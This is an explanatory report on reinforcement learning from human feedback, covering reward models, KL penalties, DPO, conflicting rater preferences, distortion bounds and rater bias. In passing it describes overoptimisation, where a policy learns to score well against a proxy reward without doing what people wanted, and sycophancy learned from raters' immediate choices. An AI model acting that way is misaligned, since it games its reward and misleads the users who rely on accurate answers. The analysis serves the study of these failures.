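# Human Feedback as an Approximation to Desired AI Behaviour, and the Limits of Weak Supervision

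## How training on human feedback works and what it replaces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs instead of on a written definition of a good output. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers developed the method in simulated robotics and video games. It later became the usual way to prepare large language models, the programs behind chatbots, for release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models that depended on it.

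In this report, the policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. The reward model predicts people's choices, and its score serves as the training reward. A rater is anyone who judges outputs for training (company papers usually write "labeller"), and a comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs for the same prompt. The reward model's score is a proxy, a quantity that developers can measure in place of the one they care about.

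### Recognising what nobody can define

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that led to higher reward. This works well for chess and video games, where the rules supply the reward, but badly for household chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Nobody knows the right formula, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted.

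Developers could demonstrate a task and train the machine to imitate them, but only if a person can perform the task, which rules out steering a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. A person could also watch the machine and give the reward directly, but training can run through thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can practically watch. Neither method suited the large class of tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it or write it down. For these tasks, Christiano and colleagues proposed collecting a modest number of human judgements, fitting a reward to them, and using that reward to score the rest of the machine's behaviour.

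The difficulty took a different form with language models, which already had an easily stated objective, to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave an example of the difference. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model that faithfully imitates human text might assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A good model should be aware of the misconception but not assert it that often.

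### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. A policy controlled the robot, and the program showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of its movements. The person picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare. A neural network fitted a reward to all the choices so far, and the policy trained against that reward while new comparisons kept arriving. The hired raters received one or two sentences of instruction for each task and typically took three to five seconds per pair.

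Most of these tasks had a true score, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to measure the outcome. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policy improved substantially on most of the seven, but it never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each result with human raters came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

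In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. The task had no true score, because nobody had a formula for a backflip. The result is good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal that is hard to write down. It is weaker evidence about what hired raters convey, because the researchers made these comparisons themselves and had a definite picture of what they wanted.

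In the 2017 experiments, people gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored them, and comparisons were still the most common form of feedback when Casper and colleagues surveyed the field six years later. The experiments also showed that collecting comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the beginning, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and played the same rally over and over. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, so human error did not cause the failure. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of what mattered. This is an early case of overoptimisation, training against a proxy past the point where true quality begins to fall.

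### InstructGPT and the standard pipeline

Researchers had already used the method to train models to summarise text when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to whatever customers asked of GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time. They called the result InstructGPT, and its training steps became the template for later work.

OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write demonstrations, which were the answers they thought a good model should give. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from customers and from the contractors themselves. Ordinary supervised training on these answers turned GPT-3 into a model that at least attempted to follow instructions. This model is the starting policy for the rest of the training.

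For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine answers at a time from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four ranked answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

The researchers next trained the reward model, a neural network with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Training adjusts the parameters until the answers that contractors preferred score higher than those they passed over.

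In the last step, the starting policy wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy in small steps towards higher scores. The reward model replaces the contractors at this stage, so no person judges the answers. The training also penalises drifting far from the starting policy. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some of the original next-word training because without it the policy became worse at several standard language tests. A developer can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons on the improved policy, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had only been through the demonstration stage.

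The main finding was that contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. The demonstration and reinforcement learning stages for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, which helps explain why other companies adopted the method so readily.

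The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and a separate group who supplied none of it agreed on 77%. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high for so complex a task, noting that researchers judging summaries in the earlier work had agreed on 73%. The separate group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on, so they were not merely fitted to the quirks of a few individuals. However, the second group came from the same vendors as the first, so the test does not cover the wider public.

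The 85% also needs careful reading because it measures the policy with the same kind of judgement that trained it. An answer that wrongly pleased a contractor in training would probably please one in the test as well. Casper and colleagues make this point about RLHF in general, arguing that failures in training and evaluation will go together when both rely on human approval. Narrower measures help somewhat. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

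### From comparisons to a score

Fitting a reward model requires some rule that links scores to choices. Both experiments used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores rA and rB, then

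P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. (The 73% is unrelated to the agreement rate among OpenAI's contractors. Two independent raters who each favour A with a probability of 73% would agree with each other only about 61% of the time.)

Training then adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the number training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. When the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the update narrows A's lead or reverses it. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt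 would not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by giving the contractors' demonstrations an average score of 0.

The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse of two answers when one is much better, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

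### From a score to a policy

The simplest plan would be to train for the highest average score and nothing else. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each answer sampled from the trained policy, we divide the probability that the trained policy gives it by the probability that the starting policy gave it. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, in units called nats. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting policy.

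Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from the starting policy. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, which came from models close to the starting policy. The penalty also preserves variety, because the policy might otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without the penalty often ended up writing nonsense.

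This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

optimal probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where r is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solve the formula for r and put the result back into the objective, which then becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this optimal one. The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same, so nothing can do better than the optimal policy itself.

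Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the starting policy gives each half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose A 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds on A by exp(2), about 7.4, and gives A 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time. The policy matches the raters' 73% only at β = 1. At the two lower values it favours A more strongly than the raters do, and at β = 0.1 it almost never gives B, which raters choose 27% of the time.

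In the same example with β = 0.5, a policy that stays at 50/50 has an average reward of 0.50 and no penalty. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1, but a penalty of 0.35 for moving away from 50/50 reduces this to 0.65. The policy that answers A 88% of the time scores 0.72 after its penalty, higher than either.

The optimum also depends on the starting policy. If that policy gave the better answer only 1% of the time, the optimum would raise this to 7% at β = 0.5 and to 99.6% at β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore preserves the starting model's faults along with its strengths, while a weak one makes the result depend almost entirely on the reward model, including its errors. Changing β cannot separate real improvements from errors in the score. The formula describes the optimum, which actual training only approaches.

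Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this formula to express an answer's reward in terms of the policy. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

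### The chain from desired behaviour to policy

The pipeline is a chain of approximations. Each stage uses only the output of the stage before it, and no stage measures whether an answer is good.

| Link | What it is | How it can depart from the link before |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour | What the people concerned would want the model to do if they understood its output and the consequences | |
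| Considered judgement | What a rater would conclude given ample time and care | The rater lacks the expertise, or wants something different from the people concerned |
| Actual choice | The answer the rater picks | Haste, missing information, or a form that records which answer is better and not by how much |
| Reward model | A score fitted to many such choices | Too few examples, examples of the wrong kind, or one score for raters who disagree |
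| Policy | The model after training against that score | Training finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons |

Ouyang and colleagues describe a fault in InstructGPT that seems to have started with the instructions given to contractors. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately because too many factors were unknown. The researchers wanted a model that admits uncertainty, so they told contractors to reward that. They suspect that the contractors then favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model picked up the pattern. They did not test this explanation, but it involves no unusual mistake, since the instruction followed from a sensible aim and the contractors did roughly what it told them to do.

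Even the first link is indefinite, because somebody has to decide who "the people concerned" are. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflected the wishes of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers whose prompts supplied the tasks. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The contractors could not see where an answer would end up or why the person who wrote the prompt needed it.

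Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF differently, by the part of the system where they arise. Their categories are human feedback, the reward model and the policy, with a shorter one for the difficulties of training the last two together. They also label a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if it needs a different method or other safeguards to compensate for it. Of the 23 problems they list, ten are fundamental: four under human feedback, four under the reward model and two under the policy. Careless mistakes by raters count as tractable, while people's inability to evaluate hard tasks well and the attempt to represent a diverse society with a single reward count as fundamental. Casper and colleagues concede that the distinction is not sharp, and the labels are their considered opinion.

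The chain and this division mostly agree from the reward model onwards, but differ before it. Casper and colleagues start from a formal description in which a person's desires fit some reward function, and feedback is a function of the person, the example and random noise. The feedback function covers everything between desired behaviour and the recorded choice. They do distinguish raters with the wrong goals from raters who cannot tell which answer is better, but place both under human feedback. Separate links are useful here because the remedies differ. More time and better tools can bring a rater's choice closer to the rater's considered judgement, but neither helps if that judgement is mistaken or belongs to the wrong person.

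The division by engineering stages captures a loop that a straight chain leaves out. The policy produces the answers that raters compare next, so features they overrate appear more and more often in the data, while features they underrate disappear. Raters cannot correct an error once the policy has stopped producing alternatives to it. Casper and colleagues also list a failure that would remain even if every link held: a policy given perfectly correct rewards in training can still behave badly in situations that training did not cover.

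### How laboratories combine judgements now

Companies no longer rely only on the standard pipeline, and how much of it they still use varies. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 mentions data from human trainers and describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but does not explain how human judgements are used in the reward.

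*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its models of that name, describes first training a set of specialist models on tasks sorted by how easily the results can be verified. Where a rule or a test case can settle whether an answer is right, as with a program that either runs correctly or does not, that automatic check supplies the reward. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single fitted score, with an AI judge guided by rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The judge is the policy itself, which reinforcement learning trains both to answer and to judge. People contribute what the report calls a minimal set of diverse annotations. DeepSeek then trains the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists, so the rewards affect it indirectly. The report credits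 the AI judge with better performance and very robust scoring, but this is the developer's assessment of its own method, and it describes one laboratory's practice.

Automatic checks replace the human rater wherever they apply, and the AI judge does most of the rating on the remaining tasks. Human judgement enters earlier, through a small number of annotations and the choice of what the criteria include or omit. The same network also serves as both reward model and policy, so a gap in its understanding of a task could affect both the answer and the mark that answer receives.

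*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to add up a score against a rubric, an overall score for the answer and a score from code into a single number. The overall score counts for more early in training, and the other two count for more later. The code can check only surface requirements such as length, formatting or the presence of a keyword. The method also has no explicit way to resolve severe disagreements between the three scores.

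*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons one step earlier, to train the model that writes the rubrics. The model earns a reward when scoring with its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. An AI judge adds to the reward based on the rubric's quality, and an automatic check deducts a point if the format is broken. Only the human comparisons tie the reward directly to people's judgments of the reports.

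## What a choice between two answers says about what people want

### Four meanings of preference

RLHF trains on people's preferences, but "preference" can mean at least four things: what someone picks now, what they would pick on reflection, what is good for them, and what is right for everyone affected. These often coincide, but they differ when, for example, a man asks a chatbot for reassurance about putting his family's savings into a café that, by his own figures, will run out of cash in its sixth month. One answer says the plan sounds great, and the other shows him when the money runs out.

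If he has to choose on the spot, he may well pick the reassuring answer. If he first went through the sums with a patient friend, he would probably pick the warning. But he may already know the risk, have signed the lease and want encouragement on the night before he opens. What he would choose may also differ from what is good for him, because he could understand everything, still choose the gamble and end up worse off. (Some philosophers define a person's good as whatever that person would want if fully informed, which removes this difference.) His wife owns half the savings but is not part of the conversation.

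The behaviour RLHF aims for is closest to what everyone concerned would choose on reflection. A comparison between two answers records an immediate choice, usually made by a contractor who knows nothing about the user's circumstances. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gave a clinical example of this problem, saying that telling people they are doing fine "might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years". Training on immediate choices can therefore teach a model sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted.

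Even one person's preference is ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. In each sense, a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons. A rater might pick the warning because it is honest, specific or shorter. Each reason predicts a different choice on the next prompt, but the reward model is trained on the choice without the reason, so it may generalise from the wrong one.

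A developer who fits a reward to comparisons makes three large assumptions: that everything people value can be placed on one shared scale, that raters' errors depend only on how far apart two answers are on that scale, and that raters can stand in for the people affected.

### One scale of value

The reassuring answer is kinder and the warning is more honest. Giving each answer a single score requires a fixed trade-off between kindness and honesty, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people do not always have one. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this distinction. A person who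 cannot weigh two answers against each other and a person who finds them exactly equal both produce choices that split 50/50, so the reward model gives the two answers the same score in both cases.

The usual reply is that a model has to give some answer, so something must settle the trade-off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that rewards are useful because they are compact; a long list of comparisons would be more faithful but of little help in new situations. They also accept a single scale for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For broader uses, they suggest keeping several scores or a range of values so that hard choices stay visible. Someone still has to make the trade-off later, but can do so deliberately. Fitting a single score sets the relative weight of each value without anyone choosing it.

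### Noise, bias and values

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for mistakes, but only of one kind. If a person values the two answers at vA and vB, and a number k multiplies the gap between them, the formula becomes

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(vA − vB)))

where k measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At k = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at very high k the person never slips. (Researchers usually write β for this number and call it the rationality parameter. The letter k avoids confusion with the weight on the KL penalty.) With one k for everybody, the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in value.

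Psychologists have documented many systematic mistakes in human judgment. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Because the errors are all in the same direction, a reward fitted to these answers would treat the mistake as something people value.

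Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no method can separate a person's mistakes from their values using behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation does not help.

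Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann treated an explanation of behaviour as a pair, made up of a person's values and a planner that turns those values into actions. They measured its simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that this measure favours the contrived explanations. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and values exactly what they do at each moment. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, so it is probably longer, though the argument for this is informal. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives an equally simple account, in which the person wants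 the opposite and acts against those wants.

In the café case, the man who picks reassurance may be choosing what he wants, which is comfort, or he may want the truth but find it hard to face. His choices are consistent with both explanations.

The theorem does not imply that RLHF must fail, because RLHF assumes a particular planner, the noisy chooser in the formula above. But comparisons can't confirm the most important part of that assumption, because a bias that affects every choice looks just like a value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs what they call normative assumptions, premises about what people value or what counts as rational, which observation cannot supply. They see "no reason for despair", because people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, and so must already share some of these premises. The agreement is limited, though, and they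 cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational or changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such premise, resource rationality: people use limited time and attention sensibly, and many apparent biases result from saving effort. A system built on this idea would give more weight to choices that people had deliberated over for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They objected that it seemed extremely difficult to apply and that it equated human goals with evolution's. The second objection applies less to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who ask how people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed. They have decided to count reflective choices over immediate ones, and they cannot justify that decision by observing people's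 behaviour.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the decision to an AI judge. For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the training sets

k = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which discounting sets in and s controls how sharply it does so. A choice that looks sound gets a k near 1 and counts almost fully. One that looks biased gets a k near 0 and has hardly any effect. The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a trap still counts.

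The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed k gave the sound answer less than 2% of the time, because the policy maximises the score and so almost always gives the answer that raters chose more often. Other fixed values did no better, as expected, since a constant k only rescales the scores. The untrained model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time, and the model trained with a varying k gave it 67.6% of the time.

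The effect is large, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method gained over 80 percentage points on fixed-k training. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the method gained at most one point. The researchers also used known correct answers, both to correct the judge, with 20 annotated examples per bias, and to choose the settings that best separated sound labels from biased ones.

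It is much less clear how this would apply to the café, where people can reasonably disagree about whether wanting reassurance is a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when an AI model overrules what people explicitly chose. They respond that they do this only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. The normative assumptions here come from the judge, and a developer who adopts the method adopts them too.

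### What happens when raters are pooled

Raters who understand every answer perfectly may still want different things. Recruiting raters who match a company's users in age, income and outlook does not solve this problem.

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The raters match this population exactly and always choose the answer they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. Yet the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Training then exaggerates A's lead. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and a policy that starts out giving each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time, for an average value of 0.66.

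*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which benefits them slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

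Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited pooled comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate a point for every candidate ranked below it. With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with more, the winner can depend on which other answers are included. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, but B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so B gets the higher score. Adding C therefore reverses the order of A and B, even though nobody prefers C to B.

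The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value under some conditions, for example when the hidden context shifts the value of every answer by independent random amounts drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Ordinary variation in raters' moods might roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because the grant matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

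Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons, however many it receives. The 60/40 example shows why. If the minority valued B at 1.1 instead of 10, B's average would be 0.44 and A would be the better answer, but people would make exactly the same choices.

Whether average value is the right target is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count limits their influence. A known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want, and a rater with an agenda could manipulate a reward model in the same way.

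### How large the loss can be

The example assumed that raters never make mistakes, but mistakes would have helped. Suppose everyone follows the choice formula with k = 1. People who value A at 1 pick it only 73% of the time, while people who value B at 10 almost always pick B. A wins 44% of the comparisons, so B takes the lead. In this model, people make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes reveal how much they care. When k rises above about 1.6, A's supporters pick it more than five times out of six, and A regains the lead.

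Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much value pooling can lose in the worst case. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained policy delivers. A policy that always gives A in the example has a distortion of 4/0.6, or 6.7. In their model, every person's values lie between 0 and 1 and everyone follows the choice formula with the same k. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

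(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

which is close to k/2 when k is large. For RLHF without a KL limit, the distortion is never more than the square of this number.

| k | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can rule out | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

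The proof uses a population much like the one in the example. A small minority values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and gives every other answer a tiny value. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the groups so that every pair of answers splits 50/50. The comparisons then give no information about which answer is special, so any method can only guess.

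With a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, people compare one answer, c, much more often than the other two, a and b. The reward model fits the common comparisons with c at the cost of accuracy on the rare ones between a and b. The starting policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit keeps it that way, so the trained policy must mostly give a or b, and it can end up favouring the one with much less value. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any given k. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a search for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum.

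These are constructed worst cases. The exponential loss occurs only when raters compare a mix of answers very different from the one the starting policy produces. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models close to the starting policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two mixes are the same.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a milder case by simulating one comparison per person from people's real ratings of four coffees. Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture of coffees, had an average worst-group distortion of 1.28, meaning that the worst-served group could have had 28% more value from the best fixed mixture for that group. A method that accounted for each person's groups reduced the figure to 1.08. Rating four coffees is very different from open-ended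 conversation, but the result suggests that ordinary disagreement may cause much less distortion than the theorems allow.

The method works only if the model can observe something informative about its users, such as their settings or saved history. Personalised answers may then do better than any single answer. In the 60/40 example, giving each group its favourite answer yields an average value of 4.6, compared with 4 for always giving B.

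### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues studied disagreement where a wrong answer could be fatal. They wrote prompts about mental-health problems that varied in severity and in how openly the user described the symptoms. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answered 90 prompts each. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating their use of a shared rubric. They then independently rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. Afterward, each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

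The raters agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. It was lowest for boundaries, or how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI model. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.203 on that factor. Across types of risk, raters disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, but the gap was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

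The interviews explain much of the disagreement about boundaries. Expert C gave a high mark only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI model and not a professional. Almost none did, so C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A's and C's average marks differed by 1.69 points. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B asked whether the answer would lead a person to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of the three experts' marks matches no psychiatrist's judgement.

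These figures probably overstate the problem for RLHF, which relies mainly on comparisons. Both statistics count one rater's consistently stricter scoring as disagreement, but that strictness doesn't affect which of two answers the rater prefers. C's nearly constant 2s would mostly become ties. The raters' different priorities would still matter whenever one answer is safer and the other is warmer. The study also has only three raters, all trained in the United States, and nobody rated the same answer twice, so it can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that such disagreement exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

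### Error or information

An agreement rate alone cannot show whether raters are making mistakes or want different things. Suppose every rater shares the same values and picks the better answer 84% of the time. Two raters will then agree on about 73% of comparisons, the rate among the InstructGPT contractors. They will also agree about 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but 84% of raters want one thing and 16% want the opposite. Averaging the choices removes errors in the first case, but in the second it removes what the minority wants.

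Showing raters the same pair again would help to tell these cases apart, since a careless choice is more likely to change than a settled view. Asking for reasons helps too. Some disagreement comes from missing facts. Expert B pointed out that each rater has to imagine who will receive the answer, and may imagine a different person. More context could resolve that, but not the dispute between A and C about what an AI model must disclose. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would resolve that dispute either, because raters might come to agree out of conformity, and because, as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They recommend that raters declare their approach before they start, and that strong disagreement trigger more cautious behaviour or human review.

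Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model can detect some of this disagreement without information about who the raters were. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer a higher score 25.1% of the time. This fell to 13.4% when the new method scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested only reward models, not policies trained against them. Scoring answers by their worst outcomes is suitable when an answer might do harm, but it would not favor B in the 60/40 example, where the worst outcome is 0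 for both answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change the target. They argue that an AI model should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. In the café case, the developer would ask what a good adviser owes a client who wants to hear that a failing plan will work. The adviser can be kind, but should mention the sixth month even if most clients would rather not hear about it.

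People also disagree about standards, as A and C did about disclosure. If they negotiated a standard, they would at least settle that question openly, whereas averaging their scores settles it without anyone having decided. Raters would still have to judge whether each answer meets the standard, and they could be wrong.

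## Random mistakes, shared biases and hidden information in human ratings

Raters who want the same thing from an answer can still choose the worse of two. They may make random mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or pressing the wrong button. They may share a systematic error, such as favouring the longer answer. Or the information that makes one answer worse may be hidden from them. Raters who see everything but lack the skill or time to check it are a separate problem. Asking more people reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't reveal hidden information, and it makes systematic errors worse.

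### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and raters err independently. The majority vote of nine raters would then be right about 90% of the time, and with 101 raters it would almost never be wrong.

Suppose a shared bias leaves each rater right only 40% of the time. A majority of nine is then right 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. If raters see no evidence of the difference between two answers, each rater is right half the time, and so is the majority.

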